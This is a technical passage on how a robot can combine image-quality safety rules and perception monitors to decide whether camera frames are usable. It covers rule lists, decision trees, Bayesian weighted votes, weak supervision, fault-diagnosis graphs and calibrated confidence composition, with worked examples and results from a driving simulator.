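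Worst-of treats all seven safety rules alike, but the researchers propose weighting them by predictor importance, which measures how much each rule contributes to the tree's decisions. They report that a programmer wrote the tree-inferred rules faster than the other handwritten ones. The tree-inferred rules also scored better than the other two handwritten schemes, though not as well as the trees themselves.

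Predictor importance can mislead because it depends on which faults the images contain. If the set has few frozen pictures, the tree will hardly use OF, and OF will get a low importance even though no other rule checks for a frozen camera. An engineer who then lowered its weight would remove the robot's only protection against that fault. A rule can also look unimportant because it overlaps with another. BN and BF carry almost the same information, so once the tree has tested BF it gains little from BN, and BN gets a low importance although it could do nearly the same job. It is therefore risky to reduce any rule's weight without first checking that its hazard is well represented in the images.

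### Algorithms that write the rule sequence

An algorithm can also write the whole sequence. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) calls such sequences "decision lists". Its algorithm looks for a condition that picks out only usable or only unusable images, adds that condition as the next line, removes the images it covers and repeats until no images are left. If any list with conditions of the permitted length fits all the images, the algorithm will find one, whichever suitable conditions it picks first.

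Usability labels are subjective, so a list that fits all of them may not exist, and Rivest left noisy labels as an open problem. A perfect fit also has little value by itself, because turning every training example into a line can produce one. Rivest calls such lists uninteresting because they are as long as the data and may predict poorly. Finding the shortest list that fits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

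Rivest's paper also uses a bound on how many examples are enough. If there are N possible lists and one of them is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every list that fits *m* random examples has an error rate of at most ε, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

With seven safety rules, a choice between accept and reject, and conditions that each use a single verdict, there are 21 possible conditions (seven rules times three verdicts), and N is at most 2 × 3^21 × 21!. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound requires about 1,440 images. If conditions may use two verdicts, it requires about 23,000. These figures cover the worst case, so a good list may need far fewer images. But with 203 images, the engineers don't have the bound's guarantee and depend on testing the list on images they held back.

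Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best list for a given score and proves that no other list does better. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

share of training examples decided wrongly + λ × number of lines

The constant λ sets the penalty for each line. If λ is 0.01, a new line is penalized as much as wrong decisions on 1% of the examples.

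CORELS builds lists from the top, one condition at a time. Later lines can't undo the errors of earlier ones, and each line adds a penalty, so the opening lines set a minimum score for all lists that begin with them. If this minimum is no better than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards all those lists without examining them. Once it has examined or discarded every possibility, the best list found is provably optimal. On data sets with hundreds of candidate conditions and thousands of observations, CORELS generally found the optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. Its accuracy on new data was similar to or better than that of CART and C4.5, two popular algorithms that build trees by choosing the best next test without looking further ahead. The main tests were on criminal reoffending and police searches, so they provide no direct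 evidence about image rules.

The proof applies only to the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen score, and that score suits a safety layer poorly. With λ at 0.01 and 203 images, a line that prevents two errors lowers the error share by 0.99 percentage points but adds a penalty of 1 point, so the optimal list leaves it out. If those two images are the only ones from a frozen camera, the optimal list has no protection against freezing. The score also treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad. CORELS sets the default to the majority label of the images that the earlier lines don't cover. Most of the farm images are usable, so the default could easily be "accept", the opposite of what a safety engineer would want for unseen patterns.

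Angelino and colleagues note that CORELS could weight false positives and false negatives differently, although they did not try it. *Falling Trees* (2026) describes a related method that already has such a weight. It produces falling rule lists, in which the probability of the outcome of interest decreases from line to line. If that outcome is "unusable", a higher weight penalizes missed faults more heavily, and the most dangerous patterns come first in the list.

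According to Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, CORELS handles hundreds of thousands of examples but only a small number of features, which suits seven rules with three verdicts each. Some later algorithms construct the conditions during the search instead of taking them from a prepared set, and minimise the total number of tests in the list. *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling* (2024) speeds up learning by using a random sample and limits how far the accuracy can deviate as a result. This is of little use to engineers who have only a few hundred images.

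Exact search would probably not be much more accurate than the loop that the engineers run by hand. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) points out that greedy methods often turn out to be optimal or close to it once someone computes the optimum. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal decision trees beat greedy ones by a few percentage points on new data. Two percentage points on 203 test images is about four images, and a second person labelling the set could easily change that many labels. A proof of optimality is still useful because it lets the engineers stop looking for a better list of the same kind.

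Vidal and Ferry also stress that many different models often perform almost equally well, so engineers can choose among them on other grounds. For a safety layer, an algorithm could produce every list that scores within, say, 1% of the best, and the engineers could pick one in which every line corresponds to a hazard. They would then know how much accuracy on the training images they had given up for a list they can justify.

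Decision trees offer the same kind of choice. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compared lists and trees that can leave difficult cases to another model, much as a rule sequence leaves them to its default. It found no evidence of a difference between the two when both were carefully tuned and decided the same share of cases themselves.

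## Learned decision trees and weighted votes

An engineer can read a learned tree for ideas and then write compound rules by hand, or the robot can run the tree itself. Running the tree leaves the safety rules as the engineers wrote them, each with its own formula and hazard. The learning algorithm sets only how much each verdict counts and how the verdicts are combined.

The case for writing the rules by hand and learning how to combine them is that engineers can list what may go wrong with a lens and write a check for it, while labelled images are a better guide to which verdicts matter together. A neural network trained directly on the pixels would also learn from labelled images, but it would choose its own features, and nobody could tell which hazard each one represented. A tree over the seven image rules has seven inputs with known meanings. *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple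 Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* argues that a reviewer can follow an image through such a tree step by step, whereas neural networks remain black boxes even when the reviewer has the whole trained model.

### Growing a tree

The algorithm starts with all training images in one group and tries every available yes-or-no test on them. It keeps the test that best separates usable from unusable images, then repeats this within each of the two new groups. A group it does not split further is a leaf, and the leaf's decision is the most common label among its images.

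To compare tests, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is the Gini impurity. If a share *p* of the images in a group is unusable, it is

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

A group's impurity is 0 if all its images have the same label and 0.5 if half are unusable. A test's score is the average impurity of the two groups it produces, weighted by their size.

Take an invented training set of 100 images, 40 of them unusable, which has an impurity of 0.48. Three of the possible first tests give these results:

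| Test | Images that meet it (usable / unusable) | Other images (usable / unusable) | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR is bad | 2 / 18 | 58 / 22 | 0.355 |
| BF is bad | 2 / 14 | 58 / 26 | 0.394 |
| CA top is warn or bad | 6 / 14 | 54 / 26 | 0.435 |

The test on FR leaves the least impurity, so it comes first. Among the 80 images where FR is not bad, the best test is the one on BF, and after that the one on CA top. The finished tree has four leaves:

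| Leaf | Usable | Unusable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR is bad | 2 | 18 | bad |
| FR is not bad, BF is bad | 2 | 12 | bad |
| FR and BF are not bad, CA top is warn or bad | 4 | 8 | bad |
| All other images | 52 | 2 | ok |

The fogged picture of the pedestrian, with FR bad and the other six rules ok, goes straight into the first leaf, and the robot rejects it. The other six rules cannot outvote FR because the tree does not test them on this path. The picture of the smooth wall goes into the same leaf and causes a false alarm. The two usable images in that leaf could well be pictures of this kind.

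### Pruning it back

The algorithm could keep splitting the last leaf until it isolated the two unusable images there. With only two images to separate, it would probably pick a test that fits them by chance. Stopping early can prevent this, but it would also miss cases where a test that hardly helps by itself makes the next test very useful. The usual practice, which the 2019 study also followed, is to grow the tree too large and then prune it. Pruning replaces a branch and everything below it with a single leaf.

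The engineers use cross-validation to decide how far to prune. They divide the 100 images into five groups of 20, grow a tree on four of the groups, prune it to several sizes and count each version's errors on the fifth. They repeat this until each group has been the test group once, then add up the errors for each size. In the table below, the four smaller trees come from the example, but the nine-leaf row and all the cross-validation figures are invented.

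| Leaves | Training errors | Missed faults among them | Cross-validation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The nine-leaf tree performs best on the training images but worse than the four-leaf tree on images not used to grow it. Cross-validation therefore picks four leaves, but by only two errors, and a slightly different set of images could have favoured three. The tree would then lose its test on CA top, and its missed faults on the training images would rise from 2 to 10. The total error count would rise by less, because the smaller tree also has fewer false alarms. Counting each missed fault as five errors makes pruning much less likely to remove the test, because the four-leaf tree then scores 18 on the training images and the three-leaf tree scores 54.

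### Raw numbers or verdicts

The researchers built some trees that take the verdicts as input and others that take the numbers behind them. With verdicts, there are only two useful tests per rule, "is it bad?" and "is it warn or bad?", which makes 14 tests for the seven rules. With raw numbers, the algorithm can place a cut between any two neighbouring values in the training data. For 203 training images, that gives up to 202 cuts per rule, or 1,414 tests for the seven rules.

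The thresholds discard a value's position within its region. Suppose images become unusable once the fullest histogram bin holds more than 30% of the pixels. A tree that uses raw values can split at 30%, but one that uses verdicts cannot, because 30% lies inside BF's warn region. Similarly, a frame whose seven values all fall just short of warn gives the tree the same input as a perfect frame.

The same trade-off occurs in wireless sensor networks, where sensors send reports to a central unit that combines them. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes one-bit reports as using few resources but losing information, full measurements as the most accurate, and reports of a few bits as a compromise. Inside a robot, sending a number is as easy as sending a verdict, so bandwidth is no reason to discard information, and the 2019 study's trees scored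 higher with raw numbers.

But raw numbers also make it easier for the algorithm to fit chance patterns in the data. They also bring back the differences in units that the verdicts removed, so the engineers would first have to convert the CA areas from pixels to fractions of the image. Splitting warn into two or three levels would recover some of the lost information and still leave verdicts that a person can name.

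### Adding up the evidence

A tree's decisions depend on how common faults were in its training data. For their later experiments, the researchers sampled the same number of images for each of the five usability labels, so 40% had label 1 or 2, as in the example above. On a working robot, the share of such images might be 1%. The first leaf of the example tree holds 45% of the unusable images (18 of 40) and 3.3% of the usable ones (2 of 60). If only 1% of frames are unusable, just 12% of the frames that reach this leaf are unusable, compared with 90% in training. The robot may still be right to reject them, depending on how much harm a missed fault would do.

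A weighted vote keeps these matters apart. Let F mean that a frame is unusable, N that it is usable, and v the full set of verdicts. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the frame is unusable:

P(F | v) / P(N | v) = [P(F) / P(N)] × [P(v | F) / P(v | N)]

If the robot accepts the frame, the expected cost is P(F | v) times the cost of a missed fault. If it rejects the frame, the expected cost is P(N | v) times the cost of a false alarm. Rejecting is cheaper when

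P(F | v) / P(N | v) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault

Now suppose the verdicts are independent among unusable frames and also among usable ones. Then P(v | F) and P(v | N) are products with one factor per rule, and taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The robot should reject the frame when

sum over all rules of ln [P(verdict | F) / P(verdict | N)] > ln [P(N) × cost of a false alarm / (P(F) × cost of a missed fault)]

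Chair and Varshney published this result in 1986 for radar and similar detectors. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, derives a slightly more general form in which correct decisions can have costs too. The original result has since been used well beyond radar. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), for example, uses it to combine several algorithms that monitor newborns in intensive care for signs of sepsis.

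Each verdict has a weight. If rule A returns bad on 90% of unusable frames and 1% of usable ones, its bad verdict weighs ln 90 = 4.5. If rule B returns bad on 60% and 20%, its bad verdict weighs only ln 3 = 1.1. The absence of an alarm also has a weight, which is ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.3 for A and ln(0.40/0.80) = −0.7 for B. The same formula applies to warn, so if a rule returns warn on 8% of unusable frames and 4% of usable ones, its warn verdict weighs ln 2 = 0.7.

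With these two rules, the total is 5.6 if both return bad, 3.8 if only A does, −1.2 if only B does and −3.0 if neither does. If 1% of frames are unusable, the best decision depends on the costs as follows:

| Cost of a missed fault, in false alarms | Threshold | Reject the frame when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | both rules return bad |
| 100 | −0.01 | A returns bad |
| 1,000 | −2.3 | either rule returns bad |
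| 10,000 | −4.6 | always |

The worst-of rule, in the third row, catches 96% of unusable frames but rejects 20.8% of usable ones, while A alone would catch 90% and reject 1%. Worst-of is worth the extra stops only if missed faults are harmful enough. In the last row, they are so harmful that no combination of verdicts from these two rules justifies driving on.

Engineers often cannot estimate such costs or how often faults occur. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices via Stylometry, Application Usage, Web Browsing* (2015), which combines clues about who is using a phone, instead sets the threshold by fixing an error rate. For a robot, engineers could decide to lose at most 1% of usable frames and lower the threshold until they reach that limit. With the two rules above, they would then follow A alone.

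### When worst-of and majority voting are optimal

If all rules have the same error rates, every bad verdict has the same weight, so only the number of bad verdicts matters. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) points out that the weighted vote then becomes an M-out-of-N vote. Majority voting and worst-of are both M-out-of-N votes, but the costs and the fault frequency determine M, which need not be one or a majority.

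Suppose seven rules all look for the same fault, each with a 90% chance of catching it and a 2% false-alarm rate, and 1% of frames have the fault. One bad verdict and six ok verdicts add up to 3.8 − 6 × 2.3, or about −9.9. Rejecting such a frame is worthwhile only if a missed fault is at least 1.9 million times as bad as a false alarm. Worst-of is therefore usually far too strict for redundant rules. Viswanathan and Varshney cite a proof that worst-of is suboptimal for large numbers of detectors.

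The seven image rules mostly detect different faults, so a rule's detection rate for its own fault is not P(verdict | F), which refers to all unusable frames. BF may catch 90% of badly exposed frames, but it does not flag most of the blurred ones. An engineer who applied the figures above, with 90% for every rule, to the fogged pedestrian would get −9.9 and wrongly accept the frame, as the simple majority vote does.

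Suppose a fifth of unusable frames are blurred. FR returns bad on 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 2% = 19.6% of unusable frames, so its bad verdict has a weight of ln(0.196/0.02) = 2.3. If each of the other six rules returns bad on 30% of unusable frames, an ok verdict from one of them has a weight of ln(0.70/0.98) = −0.34. When FR returns bad and the other six return ok, the weights add up to 0.26. If a missed fault is considered 100 times as serious as a false alarm, the threshold is −0.01, so the robot narrowly rejects the frame.

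Even this total is too low, because the verdicts are not independent among unusable frames, where a blurred picture is often well exposed. Blurred frames alone make an FR alarm with six ok verdicts about nine times as common among unusable frames as among usable ones (0.2 × 90% against 2%), so the correct total is at least ln 9, or 2.2. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the formula to dependent verdicts, but the extended formula requires estimating many more quantities. A tree avoids this particular error because it can reject a frame on FR alone and check the exposure rules only afterwards.

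The weighted vote needs little data. With three possible verdicts, each rule requires two probabilities for usable images and two for unusable ones, so seven rules require 28 probabilities, compared with 2,187 entries in a full lookup table. A small sample can still produce an infinite weight. If a rule returned bad on 12 of 33 unusable training images and on none of 170 usable ones, its estimated false-alarm rate would be zero and the weight of its bad verdict infinite, so that verdict would decide the vote regardless of the other rules. A common correction is to add two imaginary images to each group, one with a bad verdict and one without. The weight is then ln[(13/35)/(1/172)], or about 4.2.

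### Estimating accuracy without labels

A farm robot records thousands of frames an hour, and nobody will label most of them. Under certain conditions, engineers can still find out how accurate the rules are from how often the rules agree with each other.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a solution that needs only three rules and some algebra. Each verdict is +1 for "unusable" or −1 for "usable", and the unknown truth is coded the same way. For each rule, *a* is the average product of its verdict and the truth, so a rule that is right 90% of the time has *a* = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the rules make their errors independently, the average product of two rules' verdicts equals the product of their *a* values, because the truth multiplied by itself is always 1. We can't observe *a* directly, but we can calculate the average product of two rules' verdicts from how often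 they agree.

Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of frames, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, then 0.32 and 0.24. This gives

a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

and from there a₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The three rules are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The agreement rates would be the same if all three were wrong that often, so the method has to assume that the rules are better than chance.

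The general approach is called data programming. In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) have users write many small, fallible labelling rules, which may also abstain. An algorithm estimates each rule's accuracy by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable, then uses these estimates to produce labels for training another model. Compared with applying the same rules through an ordered script, similar to a rule sequence, data programming improved the F1 score by 2.34 points on average, even though experts had often spent weeks tuning such scripts. The comparison is weak evidence of how well a robot would detect a dirty lens, because the tasks involved finding facts in news and scientific texts and the scores measure the model trained on the labels.

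Safety rules pose two serious difficulties. The first is that faults are rare. Three rules that always return ok agree on every frame, so the calculation above would rate them as perfect even though they catch nothing. Engineers need separate rates for caught faults and false alarms, but the simple version gives only one accuracy per rule. Ratner and colleagues' basic model also assumes that usable and unusable frames are equally common. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) shows how to recover both rates from three rules, provided that the share of unusable frames is already known. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of frames, so halving it takes sixteen times as many frames.

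The other difficulty is that the method treats all rules as noisy readings of one hidden fact. On a blurred frame, FR disagrees with the other six precisely when it is right, so its estimated accuracy falls. BN and BF almost always agree, so they look more reliable than they are. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes an older method that checks each detector against the combined decision of all the others, which would put FR at the same disadvantage. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that two rules are similar or that one corrects another, which added 2.3 points to F1 on a task of finding disease names. Such declarations could correct the overestimate for BN and BF, but they do not help FR, which needs at least two further blur checks that work on different principles.

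### Rare and staged faults

Learned combinations still need labels, and the usual objection is that researchers stage the labelled faults because real ones are rare. For the recordings in *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems*, they shone light into the lens, covered it, and put grass, dirt, water and plastic in front of it. They simulated a frozen picture by covering the lens, which they noted was a special case. A tree trained on such images can learn to recognise a frozen camera by its dark picture, and could then miss one that froze on a bright, sharp picture of an empty field.

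The rules limit what an algorithm can learn from staged faults. A neural network could learn to recognise the particular plastic sheet or the lawn where the researchers filmed. A decision tree over safety rules gets information about either only through seven measurements, which engineers chose because they relate to known hazards.

Engineers can narrow the choice further by considering only monotone combinations, in which a worse verdict can never produce a better decision. Viswanathan and Varshney show that the best combination is monotone if every rule is better than chance and the rules err independently. Four rules that each return either bad or not bad can be combined in 65,536 ways, of which only 168 are monotone. For seven such rules, this restriction lowers the bound that Rivest used for decision lists from about 1,830 training images to about 630, which is still more than the 406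 images in the farm dataset.

These limits keep an algorithm from learning many of the wrong things, but they cannot teach it to detect a fault that is missing from the training data. For example, a monotone tree that never tests OF still accepts every frozen picture that is bright and sharp. Engineers can easily produce as many frozen sequences as they want by repeating frames from any recording, but mud, fog and failing electronics are harder to imitate. Where examples are few or doubtful, engineers can add a handwritten check before the tree to return bad whenever the rule for that hazard does, and accept the rule's false alarms.

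## Probabilistic combination and fault diagnosis

A rule sequence, a lookup table and a decision tree all turn a pattern of verdicts directly into a decision. In fault diagnosis, engineers instead treat the verdicts as symptoms. They first work out which component is faulty, or how likely the perception output is to be right, and then choose what the machine should do. For example, a robot with a dirty camera can continue slowly using its laser scanner, but if the software that merges data from the two sensors has failed, the robot has no reliable merged list of obstacles.

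The weighted vote also computes a probability, but only that the frame is usable, so six ok verdicts counted against FR's alarm on the fogged pedestrian. A diagnostic model has a separate hidden variable for each possible fault and links each verdict only to the faults that can cause it.

### Linking tests to faults

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a perception system as a set of modules and their outputs. A module might be a program that finds obstacles in camera images. Each module and each output has failure modes, which are specific ways of going wrong. For instance, a list of obstacles may lack a pedestrian or place a car several metres from its true position. Each failure mode is either active or inactive at any moment, and the task is to find the active ones.

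The evidence comes from diagnostic tests that pass or fail. Each test has a scope, which is the set of failure modes it checks. If a test compares the camera's obstacles with the lidar's, its scope includes misdetections by either sensor, so a failed test suggests that one of them is wrong but doesn't show which. The diagnostic graph connects every test to the failure modes in its scope. It also contains relations engineers know in advance, for example that a module is faulty whenever its output is faulty.

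This approach began with computers that have many processors. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, build on a model from the 1960s in which processors test each other, and a faulty processor may also return wrong test results. They carry the model over to perception with four kinds of test:

- whether an input lies within its possible range
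- whether two modules agree, such as two obstacle detectors with different sensors
- whether a merged estimate fits the inputs that went into it
- whether successive outputs fit together, such as two GPS positions that are no further apart than the vehicle could have travelled

The seven image rules are closest to the first kind, because each examines only the data from one camera.

How much a test result reveals depends on how reliable the test is. Antonante and colleagues define three deterministic models:

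| Model | No fault in scope | Some faults in scope | Every fault in scope active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | pass | fail | fail |
| Weak-OR | pass | fail | pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | pass | pass or fail | pass or fail |

Weak-OR describes two image classifiers with similar training data. A comparison of their labels fails if one mislabels an object, but passes if both give it the same wrong label. A fourth model, Noisy-OR, assigns probabilities to the outcomes and also allows a test to fail when nothing is wrong.

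### Two failed tests and one faulty camera

Suppose a perception system has one module that finds obstacles in lidar data, another that finds them in camera images, and a fusion module that merges the two lists. Test 1 compares the lidar obstacles with the camera obstacles, test 2 compares the camera obstacles with the merged list, and both tests fail.

If both are OR tests, five combinations of faulty modules could explain the results: the camera alone, the camera and the lidar, the camera and the fusion module, the lidar and the fusion module, or all three. If at most one module has failed, it must be the camera, because that is the only module in both tests. This assumes that the fusion module can produce a correct list from one wrong input. If it copied the camera's mistake, the two lists in test 2 would agree and the test would pass.

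The deterministic method generalises this reasoning by finding the smallest set of active failure modes consistent with the test results and the known relations. The smallest set is not always the right one. If the lidar and the fusion module had failed together, the method would still diagnose a camera failure.

The probabilistic method weighs the explanations by how likely they are. Suppose a test responds to each active fault in its scope with probability *d* and raises a false alarm for each inactive one with probability *a*. Under the Noisy-OR model, the test passes only if none of these alarms occurs:

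P(pass) = (1 − d)^(active faults in scope) × (1 − a)^(inactive faults in scope)

Now suppose that *d* is 90% and *a* is 1%, and that the camera is faulty 5% of the time and each of the other modules 2% of the time, independently. Bayes' theorem then gives these probabilities for two possible sets of test results:

| Explanation | Both tests fail | Only test 1 fails |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.9% | 46.0% |
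| Camera only | 92.6% | 11.1% |
| Lidar only | 0.8% | 42.5% |
| Fusion only | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Several faults | 4.9% | 0.4% |

When both tests fail, the camera is almost certainly at fault. When only test 1 fails, the most probable single explanation is a false alarm, yet there is a 54% probability that some module is faulty. A robot that acted on that single explanation would keep driving. For an integrity decision, it is therefore better to add up the probabilities of all explanations that include a dangerous fault and compare the sum with a threshold that reflects the consequences of a wrong decision.

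With many failure modes, listing every combination takes too long. Antonante and colleagues use a factor graph, which represents the overall probability as a product of terms, one for each test or known relation. The belief propagation algorithm passes messages along the graph to find the most probable combination of faults. It is exact if the graph has no loops and usually a good approximation otherwise. The probabilities in the terms come from labelled examples.

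The third method uses a graph neural network. Each failure mode and test result becomes a node with a short list of numbers. The nodes repeatedly exchange these numbers with their neighbours through learned functions, and the network then classifies each failure mode as active or inactive. It can learn patterns that no engineer has written into the graph, but it gives reviewers no explicit probability to check for each test.

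### Obstacle detection in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tried all three methods on Apollo Auto, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar obstacle detectors, and a fusion module. Each module's output could fail in three ways: it could contain a ghost obstacle or miss a real one, misplace an obstacle by more than 2.5 metres, or misclassify one. Each module also had one further failure mode, making 16 in total. They ran three tests on each of the six pairs of outputs, for a total of 18.

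The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck in the car's lane and two turkeys walking onto the road, with variations in daylight and weather. The software ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, and the simulator supplied the true positions and classes of the obstacles. Of the 1,650 resulting samples, 1,320 were used for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing.

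The researchers compared their methods with two simple baselines. The first marks every failure mode in the scope of a failed test as active. The second attributes each failed comparison only to the less reliable module, using a fixed ranking with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera.

The table below gives the percentage of correct answers on single snapshots. "Identification" means correctly diagnosing each failure mode, while "detection" means correctly determining whether any fault is present. GraphSAGE was the most accurate of the four neural networks at identification.

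| Method | Identification, outputs | Identification, modules | Detection, outputs | Detection, modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.72 | 83.03 | 88.48 | 64.85 |
| GraphSAGE | 96.46 | 81.97 | 89.09 | 64.24 |
| Deterministic | 93.69 | 83.18 | 89.09 | 89.09 |
| Baseline with ranking | 94.65 | 85.61 | 89.09 | 89.09 |
| Simple baseline | 89.09 | 72.12 | 89.09 | 89.09 |

The identification scores for outputs overstate how well the factor graph detects failures, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. The test set contained 1,980 output states (12 in each of 165 samples), and the reported precision and recall imply that 146 of them were active failures. A monitor that never reported a fault would therefore have been correct on 92.6% of them. The factor graph found 98 of the 146 failures and reported 17 that did not exist, which gives a precision of 85.2% and a recall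 of 67.1% with faults as the positive class.

An integrity decision depends more on detecting faults than on identifying them, and the elaborate methods were no better at detection. Both baselines apply the worst-of rule to tests, reporting a fault as soon as one test fails, and they were right on 147 of the 165 samples. The factor graph was right on 146 when judged by the modules' outputs and on 107 when judged by the modules themselves. The labels count a module as faulty exactly when its output is faulty, so copying the output results to the modules would have raised the second figure to 146. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple baseline is enough for detection and recommend the factor graph for identification.

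Combining two successive snapshots improved accuracy slightly. The factor graph's identification accuracy over all failure modes rose from 93.30% to 93.60%. The deterministic method's detection accuracy rose to 93.25%, compared with 85.28% for the baselines on the same data. The factor graph needed about 0.8 milliseconds for a single snapshot, so computing time was not an obstacle.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road and the driving software failed to react. The factor graph raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in varying light and weather, the warning time averaged 7.54 seconds, with no false alarms.

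But the alarm stopped when the deer moved out of the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar both missed the deer, so their obstacle lists agreed, every test passed, and the monitor reported no fault until the radar detected the deer again. A car that resumed driving as soon as the alarm stopped could still have hit it. Latching the alarm, as Autoware can do, would prevent this.

### How many faults the tests can separate

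Before running a system, engineers can calculate how many simultaneous faults its tests can identify. A diagnostic graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify exactly which failure modes are active when no more than κ are active. The three-module example, with one failure mode per module, has a κ of 1. Each single fault produces a different pattern of results, but two failed tests could mean that only the camera is faulty or that both the camera and lidar are.

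When each Weak-OR test covers two failure modes, the tests can identify up to κ simultaneous faults only if there are at least 2κ + 1 failure modes and each appears in at least κ tests. Identifying two simultaneous faults therefore takes at least five failure modes, each in at least two tests. Large groups of failure modes must also share tests with enough failure modes outside the group.

The graph for Apollo Auto has a κ of 5 if its tests behave as OR tests and 3 if they behave as Weak-OR tests. If they behave as Weaker-OR tests, κ is 0, because a faulty module may pass every test and look the same as a healthy one. The deterministic monitor in the experiment assumed Weaker-OR tests, so the guarantee did not cover it. A real test can also break the stronger assumptions. In the deer example, the camera was wrong, but the comparison of camera and radar passed because it only considers the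 area both can see.

For probabilistic and learned methods, Antonante and colleagues give a bound on the average number of wrongly classified failure modes per sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected mistakes ≤ average mistakes on n samples + N × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

The factor graph made 0.39 mistakes per test sample on the 12 output failure modes. With only the 165 test samples and δ at 5%, the bound's second term adds 1.27 to this, giving a bound of 1.66, more than four times the observed rate. The bound also requires independent samples from the conditions the vehicle will meet later. Snapshots taken 0.3 seconds apart in the same ten scenarios hardly meet that requirement.

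A diagnostic graph needs a list of failure modes, a known scope for each test and, above all, tests whose scopes overlap. The seven image rules overlap little. If each rule had its own failure mode, a bad verdict would indicate that fault, and the deterministic method would reject the same frames as a rule that rejects a frame on any bad verdict.

The graph becomes useful once engineers add a test that compares the camera with another sensor. A fogged camera facing a pedestrian and a healthy camera facing a smooth wall produce the same seven verdicts, but in the first case the lidar detects a person whom the camera misses. The comparison fails, and together with FR's alarm this points to a camera fault. In front of the wall the comparison can pass, which makes a false alarm from FR more likely. But a pass is only weak evidence that the camera is healthy, because a fogged camera also agrees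 with the lidar when there is nobody to detect.

### Combining calibrated confidences

A verdict of "warn" does not indicate how likely a problem is. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) replaces such verdicts with probabilities. The method starts from a mathematical proof that a machine is safe under certain assumptions, such as limited sensor noise. Each monitor outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that one assumption holds. A composition function then combines these values into a single confidence that the proof applies.

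This works only if the monitors are calibrated, which means that an assumption holds in 80% of the cases where its monitor outputs 0.8. Most monitors are not calibrated at first. The researchers correct them with Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve from a monitor's output to the observed frequency with which its assumption holds. They can also make the fit more cautious by giving overconfident mistakes more weight.

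Two measures describe the remaining error. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the true frequency. The conservative calibration error, which the paper introduces, is the largest amount by which the confidence exceeds the true frequency. It counts only overstatement because missed alarms are unsafe, while false alarms are safe. If it is zero or negative, the monitor never overstates safety.

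The composition function depends on how the assumptions combine logically. If either of two redundant sensors is enough, the confidence is M₁ + M₂ − P(both hold), where M₁ and M₂ are the two monitors' outputs. If all assumptions must hold, the paper offers five functions:

| Function | How it combines two monitors | Result for 0.9 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | M₁ × M₂ | 0.72 |
| Weighted average | w₁M₁ + w₂M₂, with more weight on the monitor that varies less | 0.85 with equal weights |
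| Power product | (M₁ × M₂)² | 0.52 |
| Logistic regression | A learned weighted sum, converted to a probability | Depends on the data |
| Sequential Bayes | A running estimate that rises when the two outputs are typical of moments when both assumptions hold | Depends on the data |

If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both assumptions hold must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, however the two are related. The average, 0.85, therefore overstates it. In the fogged pedestrian example, the average would make the same mistake as the majority vote. If FR's monitor output 0.05 and the other six output 0.98, the average would be 0.85, but the product would be 0.04.

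The power product is meant to be especially cautious, but it becomes unusable with many monitors because it raises each output to the power of the number of monitors. If seven monitors all output 0.95, their product is 0.70 and their power product is 0.08.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove error bounds for the product, but only for two monitors. The bounds mainly require that each monitor's calibration error has a known limit and that the assumptions are independent given the combined confidence. If each monitor is off by at most 0.05 and the product is *x*, the true probability is at least (x − 0.05)². A combined confidence of 0.9 guarantees a true probability of only about 72%, and one of 0.5 guarantees only about 20%. The paper gives no comparable guarantee for the average or for logistic regression, because either can return a high value when one monitor's confidence is close to zero.

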